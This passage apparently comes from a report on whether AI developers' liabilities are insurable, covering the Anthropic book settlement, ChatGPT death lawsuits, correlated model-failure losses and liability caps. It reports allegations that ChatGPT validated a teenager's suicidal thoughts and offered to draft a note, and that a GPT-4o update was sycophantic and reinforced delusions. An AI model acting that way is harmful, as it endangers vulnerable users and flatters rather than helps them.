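But "wilful" has a narrower meaning in section 533 than in copyright law. Reckless infringement can count as wilful and lead to damages of $150,000 per work, but the California Supreme Court wrote in *J. C. Penney Casualty Insurance v. M. K.* (1991) that section 533 does not rule out cover for reckless acts. A court could therefore find that a developer infringed copyright wilfully, and the developer could still argue that its insurer should pay.

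Anthropic could have told its insurers that it believed its copying was fair use, and Alsup agreed about training. The insurers could have answered that it downloaded millions of books from pirate websites deliberately. The settlement left this argument open as well, because an insurer may dispute cover even when no court has ruled on the customer's intentions. Cover is least dependable for the largest awards, because the evidence most likely to produce enormous damages, such as messages showing that staff knew they were breaking the law, would also give insurers their best reason to refuse payment.

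Timing also makes such claims hard to insure. Anthropic had downloaded the books by August 2022, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, and the authors sued two years later. An insurer selling a policy after the suit was filed would normally exclude it or charge a premium close to the expected cost of settling it. Even before anyone sues, insurers that sell claims-made policies usually ask applicants about facts that could lead to a claim. If a developer discloses that it holds pirated books, the insurer will probably exclude claims over them. If the developer conceals this, the insurer may later be able to cancel the policy or refuse to pay.

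Copyright losses can also be highly correlated. Anthropic's downloads led to claims over 482,460 books at once. Many policies treat claims with a common cause as a single claim, so one limit would have to cover them all. This protects the insurer from paying separately for each book, but leaves the developer with nearly all of a large loss.

Several developers may also have copied books from the same websites. Copyright owners have brought dozens of cases against technology companies over AI training, and some lawyers expect about $3,000 per book to become a benchmark for settling them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement*. If an insurer had sold a $25 million layer to each of four developers that copied from the same websites, one successful legal argument could cost it $100 million. A higher court could also rule in favour of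 all four, but the insurer's losses on all four policies would still depend on the same legal question.

### Defence costs and who paid the settlement

A liability insurer in California can owe a customer's defence costs without owing the damages. In *Downey Venture v. LMI Insurance* (1998), a state appeal court held that section 533 barred an insurer from paying damages for malicious prosecution, but that the insurer still had to fund the defence. Some other policies cover only defence costs, and others deduct those costs from the limit available for damages.

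Defence cover matters much less in a case like this one than it does for a small company that could not otherwise afford to fight a lawsuit. The authors' lawyers valued their work, including expected work until February 2027, at $27.1 million. If Anthropic's defence cost about the same, insurance for all of it would have covered less than 2 per cent of the combined cost of the defence and the settlement.

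Nobody outside the negotiations appears to know how much, if anything, insurers contributed to the settlement. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, reported that Anthropic was partly using its own funds (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2025). EconoFact says it is unclear what share Anthropic is paying directly. The word "partly" is consistent with a payment from insurers but does not establish one.

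Anthropic's accounts do not settle the question either. It paid $300 million towards the settlement in 2025 and recorded the remaining $1.2 billion as a liability on 30 June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. These figures show what Anthropic owed the authors, but American accounting rules generally require a company to report money it expects from insurers separately, so the liability does not rule out insurers later repaying some of it. The public evidence shows only that Anthropic has told investors its insurance did not cover the whole settlement.

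### Insurers that do sell intellectual-property cover

Some insurers advertise cover for this kind of claim. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers publicly claimed to cover intellectual-property infringement under nine products. Only one other threat had as many. They name Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC as insurers known for covering the defence of infringement claims. They also put infringement in their most insurable category, because losses from one use of AI are often independent of losses from another, and because policy limits cap them.

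This is evidence that insurers do not refuse all AI copyright risk. But Leung and colleagues relied mostly on public marketing material, and they warn that a count based on policy wording would be substantially lower. Their reasons for calling infringement insurable also apply better to businesses that use AI than to developers. If a retailer's chatbot copies a photographer's picture into an advertisement, the claim concerns one picture and is largely independent of claims against other retailers. Claims against a developer that has copied a whole library are not independent in this way.

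Developers might find it easier to insure their future conduct. Alsup's ruling gives underwriters records to check, such as receipts and licences for the books in a training set. An insurer could cover only material the developer collected after a certain date, but that would leave out older copying, which most of the large lawsuits concern.

### Copyright claims still open

Copyright owners validly withdrew 1,802 works from the Anthropic settlement before the deadline, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued the company. Some hope to win far more than the settlement's $3,000 a book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). At the maximum for wilful infringement, damages for 1,802 works would total $270 million, compared with $5.4 million at the settlement rate. The total could be higher because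 some of the lawsuits also accuse Anthropic of removing copyright information, which can bring separate damages.

Music publishers have a larger claim. Their first lawsuit against Anthropic, filed in October 2023, covered about 500 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. A later one concerns more than 20,000 songs, and Thubron puts its value at $3 billion. That equals $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs, so it is probably a maximum rather than a forecast. At $3,000 a song, the total would be $60 million. The publishers' more recent cases are at an early stage, and Anthropic's share prospectus describes the damages they seek as unspecified, NDTV Profit reports.

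Anthropic also faces four copyright cases in Canada, including one that a group of news publishers filed in October 2026. It denies the allegations in its unresolved cases and has not estimated their total cost.

OpenAI is defending lawsuits by authors and The New York Times that could lead to billions of dollars in damages, according to Semafor. In July 2026, copyright cases against OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pending in American courts. The size of any class will matter as much in those cases as it did in Anthropic's. Damages could reach up to $150 million for a class covering 1,000 registered books and up to $15 billion for one covering 100,000.

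## Lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. A claim over a death should fit a general liability policy better than a copyright claim does, but it is still uncertain whether OpenAI's insurers would have to pay.

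### The Raine case

The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). They have not said how much they are seeking in damages.

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven legal claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over a failure to warn users. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Two more claims make the same accusations under negligence law, so the parents would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. A fifth uses California's law against unfair business practices.

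A wrongful-death claim compensates Adam's parents for their own loss, while a survival action pursues claims Adam could have brought if he had lived. A survival action can lead to punitive damages, which California does not allow insurers to pay.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot, according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says that Adam told ChatGPT he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, and that he had asked people around him for help and been ignored. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

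In February 2026, a judge grouped the case with 11 others so one court could manage them all. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. By August, that judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI was responsible for Adam's death.

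### Later suits

The lawyers who asked for the cases to be grouped described eight, including the Raines'. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, users say ChatGPT harmed their own mental health. Four more suits joined the group before the order. First County Bank filed one of these for the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son killed her and then himself after discussing his delusions with ChatGPT.

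More suits followed in 2026. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over another suicide, makes the same seven legal claims as the Raines' suit. In October, the campaign group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four suits in San Francisco (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A Lebanese family whose 15-year-old son died in April brought one of them. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI also faces three suits in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

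These add up to at least 21 private suits over deaths and other injuries. Nobody appears to publish a complete count, and the real number is probably higher.

Nine states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight others on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of misleading the public, and parents in particular, about how safe ChatGPT was. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each suit is in a different state's courts.

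### Unsettled law and the price of cover

An underwriter who expects a successful death claim to cost $10 million would put the average cost per claim at $500,000 if 5 per cent of claims succeed, and at $5 million if half do. The underwriter has no past verdicts against chatbot developers to help choose between those figures, and one appeal ruling could change the odds for every pending claim at once.

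#### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, but generally not to services or ideas. OpenAI told a federal court in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). In May 2025, another federal judge in Florida had allowed product claims to proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot, over the suicide of a 14-year-old. That preliminary ruling covered only defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed, and the case later settled.

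California's state courts may be less receptive to product-liability claims. In lawsuits accusing social-media companies of addicting children, a Los Angeles judge threw out the product-liability claims in 2023 but let negligence claims continue (*Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike*, 2024). In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million against them. OpenAI could therefore defeat the product-liability claims and still lose the lawsuits on negligence.

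#### What counts as a defect

Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiffs' petition lists as defects ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its human-like manner, its tendency to agree with users, and its encouragement of long conversations. Many users value these same features, so it is hard to predict whether their risks would be found to outweigh their benefits.

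Thubron reports that OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. California does not let plaintiffs use such a change to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that they may do so in a strict-liability case. Whether ChatGPT is a product may therefore also affect what evidence a jury sees.

#### Causation

The plaintiffs must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in each death. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's suicide or crime, but they make exceptions, especially when the harm was foreseeable.

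The evidence will differ from case to case. OpenAI can point to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, but the Lebanese parents say that their son, Mathias Habib, had no history of mental illness. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted nobody. Both cases have written records of the conversations, which is unusual in a suicide case and could help either side.

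#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, generally shields websites from liability for content that their users post. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI has a weaker claim to this protection than a social network does. According to Hindustan Times, Moody's Analytics has argued that the law may help AI companies less because they materially contribute to the content. OpenAI could answer that a model draws on other people's writing and responds to what the user types. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generated text.

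Even a successful Section 230 defence may be expensive. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 gives social-media companies a defence to liability, but not immunity from being sued, so they could not appeal on that ground before the case ended (Novak Jones, in *US court rules Meta, other tech companies must face thousands of lawsuits*). The decision does not bind California's state courts, but if they took the same approach, a developer might have to pay for a full trial before an appeals court considered its strongest argument.

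### Which policy might pay

General liability policies cover damages for bodily injury, but those sold to technology companies often exclude software or professional technology services. Technology errors-and-omissions policies cover those services but often exclude bodily injury. A death caused by software can therefore be left uncovered by both policies. Some insurers will add bodily injury cover to an errors-and-omissions policy, often with a lower limit.

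The Raines are also suing Altman personally, but directors-and-officers policies usually exclude bodily injury too. It is unclear whether OpenAI's reported AI cover of up to $300 million applies to claims over deaths.

OpenAI's position in court on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service could complicate its insurance. OpenAI faces strict liability if ChatGPT is a product, but if it is a service, a general liability insurer has a better case for applying an exclusion for technology services. Policies contain their own definitions, so a judge in an insurance dispute would not have to follow the ruling in the injury case.

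The date of a death can also affect whether OpenAI's insurance covers it. Under an occurrence policy, which covers harm that happens during the policy period, Adam Raine's death would fall under OpenAI's cover for April 2025, before insurers had standard exclusions for generative AI. Later deaths may fall under policies with those exclusions.

Psychological harm without physical injury is harder to insure under a general liability policy because many courts do not count emotional distress alone as bodily injury. It may also be harder to sue over. A federal court in New York dismissed social-media addiction claims because New York law requires physical injury in product cases, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

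### Meta's dispute with its insurers

General liability policies usually cover only injuries caused by an accident. In February 2026, a Delaware court applying California law ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it in thousands of social-media addiction suits. The court found that deliberately designing a platform was not an accident (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend*, 2026).

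Many of the plaintiffs accused Meta of negligence, which normally suggests an accident. Judge Sheldon Rennie wrote that their allegations still described "deliberate acts rather than accidents", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). Risk Management Magazine's *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (2026) reports that the ruling could free more than 20 insurers from paying for Meta's defence.

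The court did not decide whether the insurers must pay damages, but in California an insurer with no duty to defend a claim generally has no duty to pay damages for it either. Defence cover is also valuable in itself when there are thousands of suits, because a standard primary general liability policy pays defence costs on top of its limit.

Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call the decision "potentially troubling" for policyholders, whom their law firm represents. Meta appealed in June, and the decision apparently still stood at the start of December. A Delaware judge has sent Google's dispute with subsidiaries of the insurer AIG to California, where a court may soon consider a similar question (Atkins (2026), in *Google MDL Coverage Suit Belongs In Calif., Del. Judge Rules*).

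#### How far the ruling applies to chatbots

The ruling seriously threatens OpenAI's cover. OpenAI is based in California, so the same state's law may govern its policies. The ChatGPT plaintiffs also describe deliberate design choices meant to keep people using the product. One of the law firms behind their petition, the Social Media Victims Law Center, was founded to sue social-media companies.

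But OpenAI has an argument that Meta lacked. Under California law, a deliberate act can still lead to an accident if something unexpected happens between the act and the harm. A social-media feed that keeps a teenager scrolling is doing roughly what its designers intended. OpenAI deliberately released ChatGPT, but it can argue that nobody at the company wrote or wanted an answer encouraging suicide. This argument would be weaker if the plaintiffs proved that OpenAI knew such answers were likely.

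Cases in which a user killed someone else may be easier to insure. In *Liberty Surplus Insurance v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a company's negligent hiring could count as an accident even though its employee had deliberately abused a child. OpenAI could similarly argue that a murder it neither intended nor expected was an accident.

The Delaware ruling also has little bearing on errors-and-omissions policies, which usually cover mistakes without requiring an accident. A policy of this kind with a bodily injury extension could be more dependable than general liability cover.

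The state suits are probably the hardest to insure. States often seek civil penalties and the return of profits, which may not count as damages under a policy. An article on the law firm Perkins Coie's website makes this point about the cases against Meta and compares them with lawsuits over opioid painkillers. In 2022, Delaware's highest court ruled that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's insurers did not have to defend it against lawsuits by Ohio counties, because the counties' economic losses were too remote from individual injuries. That reasoning would not excuse an insurer from covering a lawsuit by parents over their own child's death.

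### One occurrence or twenty

Even if a policy covers these deaths, the amount it pays depends on how many occurrences they count as. General liability policies usually have a limit for each occurrence and a larger aggregate limit for the year. The retention may also apply separately to each occurrence.

Suppose 20 families each win $10 million from a developer, for a total of $200 million. The developer's insurance policy pays up to $25 million per occurrence and $100 million a year. The table shows the result with a small retention and with a large one.

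| Retention per occurrence | Number of occurrences | Insurer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | One | $25 million | $175 million |
| $1 million | Twenty | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | One | $25 million | $175 million |
| $10 million | Twenty | Nothing | $200 million |

If each death is a separate occurrence, the developer gains $75 million with the small retention but loses $25 million with the large one, because no single claim is big enough to exceed it.

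Most American courts, including California's, count occurrences by cause rather than by injury. In the ChatGPT cases, the cause could be OpenAI's decision to release a particular model, which would make one occurrence, or each user's conversation, which would make many. A developer with a large retention for each occurrence might face a dilemma, because emphasising unexpected answers in individual conversations would help show that the deaths were accidents but also suggest that each death was a separate occurrence.

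Policy wording can decide whether related losses count as one occurrence or several. Larry Silverstein, who leased the World Trade Center shortly before the attacks of 2001, had about $3.5 billion of property cover per occurrence. Juries later found that the two plane strikes were one occurrence under some insurers' wording and two under others', which raised the most he could collect to about $4.6 billion. Some insurers of drugs and other mass-produced goods avoid this uncertainty with a batch clause, which treats all injuries from the same defect as one occurrence. Insurers of AI developers could write a similar clause covering all injuries from one version of a model.

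### Very large jury awards

A "nuclear verdict" is usually defined as one of at least $10 million. Marathon Strategies, a public-relations firm, counted 135 such verdicts against companies in American courts in 2024. They totalled $31.3 billion, and the median was $51 million. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform studied 1,288 nuclear verdicts in injury and death cases from 2013 to 2022 and found a median of $21 million.

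Both organisations have an interest in the subject, since Marathon sells communications advice to companies facing lawsuits and the Chamber campaigns for limits on litigation. Their figures leave out smaller awards, settlements and cases that the defendant won, and judges often reduce large awards afterwards. The medians describe cases that went very badly for a company, so they are not forecasts for an average ChatGPT suit. An underwriter can still use them to judge how much of an insurance tower one bad verdict could use up.

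The social-media trials are a closer comparison. The $6 million award in March went to one young woman. A jury awarded New Mexico $375 million and a judge awarded it another $567 million, and Meta has said it will appeal. In August, Meta settled with a group of state attorneys general for $17.1 billion, according to *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026). The settlement is 57 times OpenAI's reported maximum AI cover.

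### Many claims over one design

Insurers can afford individual death claims. If OpenAI had $300 million of cover that applied to such claims, the cover could pay for 50 awards of $6 million, 14 at the Chamber's median or five at Marathon's. At $6 million each, the 21 private suits would cost $126 million.

The social-media litigation shows how quickly the number of claims can grow. Novak Jones reports that companies face more than 3,000 suits in federal court and about 3,300 in one California proceeding. A $6 million award in each California case would total $19.8 billion. Many will fail or settle for much less, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) says all such suits could cost the industry up to $400 billion.

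ChatGPT's popularity means many families could at least consider suing. According to the plaintiffs' petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, about a fifth of the population. Roughly 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, they would account for nearly 10,000 of those deaths even if the chatbot had no effect. Most of those deaths would never lead to a lawsuit, but a ruling that made causation easier to prove could greatly increase the number that did.

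The claims are also correlated, because the same internal documents, expert witnesses and safety tests could support all the claims about a particular model. The deaths are separate events, and plaintiffs must prove causation in each case, so one family's victory does not guarantee another's. But if a jury found the model defective, lawyers would have a reason to bring more cases, and OpenAI would probably have to pay more to settle the existing ones. Insurers would then face claims under several years of occurrence policies they had already sold.

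## One faulty model and thousands of simultaneous claims

A faulty model could harm thousands of businesses in the same week, whereas the injuries in the ChatGPT lawsuits happened one at a time over many months. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision (Tom's Hardware, *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*). But he said they could not handle 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI developer's error (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). In November 2026, Aon gave a similar warning about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

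The number of claims matters less than their total cost. A thousand claims of $400,000 each come to $400 million, which insurers could presumably pay. Ten thousand claims of $1 million each come to $10 billion, about two-thirds of the value of the world's cyber insurance market in 2025. Munich Re put that market at nearly $15 billion, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*.

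### How one update could reach thousands of policies

Most businesses that use a frontier model do not run it themselves. Their software sends requests to computers that the developer controls and uses the answers that come back. A single change by the developer can therefore alter thousands of products at once. It might happen like this:

1. On a Monday, a developer releases an update that makes its model faster. The update also makes the model worse at converting units of measurement, which the developer's tests miss.
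2. By the evening, 10,000 insured businesses are using the new version. Most notice nothing, because nearly all its answers are still correct.
3. Over the next three days, a pharmacy's software prints the wrong doses on labels, an engineering firm orders steel beams of the wrong size, and a freight company overloads its lorries.
4. On Thursday, the developer finds the fault and restores the old version. This takes minutes, but the labels, beams and lorries have already gone out.
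5. Patients and clients bring claims against the businesses, which turn to their own insurers. Some of the injured people also sue the developer.

Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. Trout and colleagues recount that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025 to make it more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because many users found it sycophantic. The updated model sometimes reinforced users' delusions. The update is not known to have caused a wave of insurance claims, but it reached a very large number of people.

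Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which protects them from sudden changes until the developer retires that version. Trout and colleagues point out that a retirement could change the risk at many businesses at once.

Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also damage thousands of properties at once. But a hurricane starts outside the insured businesses and their suppliers, and its wind speed helps indicate how much damage to expect. Leung and colleagues argue that a model failure has no such outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. It also has no clear geographical boundary, a difference that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re emphasises, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Insurers can balance hurricane policies in Florida with others in Japan, but this may not spread the risk of a model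 failure, because businesses in both places may use the same model.

### Correlation in a pool of 10,000 policies

A short formula shows how much a shared cause weakens pooling. Suppose an insurer sells n similar policies. The standard deviation of the loss on one policy, written σ, measures how far that loss typically strays from its average. The correlation between the losses on any two policies, written ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the average loss per policy, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

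σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

This follows from the variance of the total loss. Each of the n policies contributes σ², and its covariance with each of the other n−1 policies contributes ρσ², so the total has variance nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss.

As the insurer sells more policies, (1−ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so when losses are correlated, the variance never falls below ρσ². The insurer can make the variance as small as it likes by adding policies only if losses are independent.

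An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year, has expected annual losses of $100 million, whatever the correlation between policies. The standard deviation of the loss on one policy is about $99,500. The table shows how much total losses can vary around the $100 million.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of total losses |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million |
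| 0.001 | $33 million |
| 0.05 | $223 million |
| 1 | $995 million |

If losses are completely correlated, either every policy has a loss or none does. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

Across 10,000 policies, even a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard deviation of losses 22 times as large as it would be if they were independent. Selling more policies does little to make the average loss more predictable. Growing from 100 policies to 10,000 reduces its standard deviation by only 8 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for independent losses.

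The standard deviation also doesn't show how bad the worst year would be. A correlation of 0.05 could arise, for example, if about 78 policyholders had a loss in an ordinary year, but about 2,300 had one when a shared model failed, once a century. That year would cost the insurer $2.3 billion. If it collected $150 million a year in premiums, it would need almost $2.2 billion of other money to survive. A 10 per cent return for the investors who supplied that money would be over $210 million a year, more than twice the expected claims.

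Leung and colleagues conclude that losses from a shared-model failure are not independent of one another and cannot be insured at an affordable premium. They argue that no customer would pay a price that reflected the largest correlated loss. They also found no publicly advertised product that covers an insurer's combined losses from such a failure.

Nobody appears to have estimated ρ for AI losses. A rough guess would not be good enough, because in the table the insurer has a somewhat volatile business if ρ is 0.001 and could go bankrupt if it is 0.05.

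### Paying through both the developer and its customers

An insurer can lose money twice on the same failure. Suppose it has sold a $25 million layer in a developer's tower, and it also insures 2,000 businesses that use the developer's model, with a limit of $1 million each. If a flawed update leads 5 per cent of those businesses to make valid claims for the full limit, the insurer pays them $100 million. If injured people also win enough from the developer to use up its tower, the insurer pays another $25 million.

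The insurer's managers know about the $25 million but may not know about the rest, because much of it is silent cover and few insurers have asked customers which models they use. Allianz Commercial warned in November 2026 that AI losses were hidden in cyber, directors-and-officers and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

Reinsurers have the same problem on a larger scale. A reinsurer might bear part of the developer's tower and also part of the losses of 20 insurers whose customers use the model. The reinsurer's total exposure could be too high even if each of those insurers had kept its own to a sensible level.

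Through subrogation, an insurer that has paid a customer's claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. The customers' insurers could try to recover their money from the developer, whose insurers would have to pay if its policies covered the claims. An insurer that covered both the developer and its customers would be recovering some of the money from itself. A $300 million insurance tower would cover 3 per cent of $10 billion in such claims.

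This reduces the capacity available to developers. An insurer that already covers thousands of businesses using a model has a good reason to refuse the developer cover or offer it a smaller limit, even if the premium is attractive. As a developer wins more customers, more insurers will be in this position.

### Liability caps and the people they do not bind

It is often unclear who is responsible for an agent's mistake. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Kalinich (2025) asked whether responsibility should fall on the software developer, the business that deployed the agent, or the person who set its instructions. Contracts between developers and their business customers settle part of this question in advance, mostly in the developers' favour. Gallagher Re notes that technology providers frequently restrict their own liability in their terms, in a report covered by *Gallagher Re report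 warns traditional insurance is failing to cover AI-related liabilities* (Mixides, 2026).

Under the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, a customer could generally recover no more than it had paid the developer in the previous 12 months. Exceptions included the developers' promises to defend customers against some copyright claims. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

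The airline Delta's dispute with the security company CrowdStrike shows how much a liability cap can matter. Delta said that a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could let it avoid the cap. California courts also refuse to enforce caps on damages for wilful injury, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025).

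Even if liability caps are enforced, claims can add up to a large sum. If every customer can recover up to a year's fees, the developer's maximum total liability is a year's revenue from those customers. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month in March 2026. If a third of that came from businesses with such a cap, their combined claims could reach $8 billion, or 27 times its reported maximum AI cover. Claims would reach that total only if every customer lost at least as much as it paid, which is very unlikely, but a few per cent of the total would use up the cover.

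#### Claims from outside the contract

A contract binds only those who agree to it. Suppose the pharmacy with the faulty labels pays the developer $50,000 a year, and a patient who took the wrong dose has a claim worth $5 million. The cap in the pharmacy's contract may limit what it can recover from the developer to $50,000. The patient never agreed to that cap and can sue the developer for the full $5 million, although the developer may argue that the pharmacy should have checked its labels.

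Google already faces a claim of this kind. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing it for at least $110 million because Google's AI-written search summary falsely stated that a state attorney general was suing Wolf River. The complaint concerns what Google told other people, so a liability cap in Google's contracts with its customers would not limit this claim.

People who have lost only money face a different obstacle. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not sue a gas company in negligence for income they lost during a leak, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The engineering firm's clients might face the same obstacle if they sued the developer over a delayed building.

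Caps therefore protect developers fairly well against customers' financial losses, but much less well against claims for deaths, injuries and defamation. They don't reduce the total loss from a shared failure, because a customer's insurer bears whatever it cannot recover from the developer.

### How concentrated the market is

Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80 per cent of deployments, but elsewhere in the same report they describe the figure as the companies' share of the market for connecting business software to AI models. The two measures could differ because a bank that spends millions on one system could count for much more in sales than in deployments.

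Neither measure shows how many insurance policies depend on each developer. Trout and colleagues indirectly acknowledge this when they say that nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents that rely on the three companies. The 80 per cent figure is good evidence that a few companies dominate the market, but an insurer could not use it to calculate its own exposure.

If three companies supply 80 per cent of the market, the largest must supply at least about 27 per cent. An insurer whose 10,000 customers matched the wider market would have at least about 2,700 relying on one developer. They would not all use the same model, since each developer sells several, including small, fast models and slower ones that reason at greater length. Trout and colleagues say these different types of model tend to fail in different ways.

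Losses could also spread across developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide roughly 60 per cent of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so an outage at one of them could disable models from several developers. Researchers have also found attacks that work on many different models. Trout and colleagues report that these attacks have so far been demonstrations, and that none has caused a major loss.

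Models may also be becoming more alike. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report in which Gallagher Re argues that competing for high scores on the same standard tests can make developers' models behave more similarly. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, from Insurance Business, says a study by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the European Union's financial system, raised the same concern about similar models. If they are right, an insurer could avoid relying on one developer and still have correlated losses.

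### CrowdStrike and the outage of November 2025

No AI model has yet caused thousands of large insurance claims at once, so insurers look to failures of other shared technology. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, according to Microsoft, the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

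In November 2025, an outage at a major technology provider caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion, according to industry assessments cited by Rosanes. Rosanes does not name the provider, but the description fits Cloudflare, which helps deliver and protect a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November, an oversized file crashed Cloudflare's systems and made many websites, including ChatGPT, unavailable for several hours.

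The table shows what the main estimates measure. Two come from Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against outages, and one from CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers.

| Event | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Tens of billions of dollars | Economic losses in the United States (Trout and colleagues) |
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, except Microsoft (Parametrix) |
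| CrowdStrike | About $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion | The insured part of that $5.4 billion (Parametrix) |
| CrowdStrike | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion | Insured losses worldwide (CyberCube) |
| November 2025 outage | $5 billion to $15 billion | Total losses, with no separate insured figure (Rosanes) |

The economic estimates differ partly because they count different businesses. Parametrix counted only the largest companies. Analysts also have to decide whether a sale made a day late counts as a loss, and whether to include passengers' wasted time as well as airlines' costs.

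Insured losses are much smaller, partly because many businesses had no cyber insurance and some of those that did were covered for attacks but not for accidental failures. Cyber policies also commonly pay for lost income only after a waiting period of around 8 to 12 hours, which would have ruled out most claims for an outage as short as Cloudflare's. Retentions and limits reduce the insured share further.

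Both events are reassuring about what insurers can bear. The higher estimate for November 2025 roughly equals the world's cyber premiums for the year, yet the cyber market carried on, so insurers must have paid only a fraction of that amount. Cyber insurance also kept getting cheaper after the CrowdStrike failure. Leung and colleagues say their thesis would be wrong if a serious failure at an AI developer caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurance. The CrowdStrike failure had roughly that outcome, although CrowdStrike was not an AI developer.

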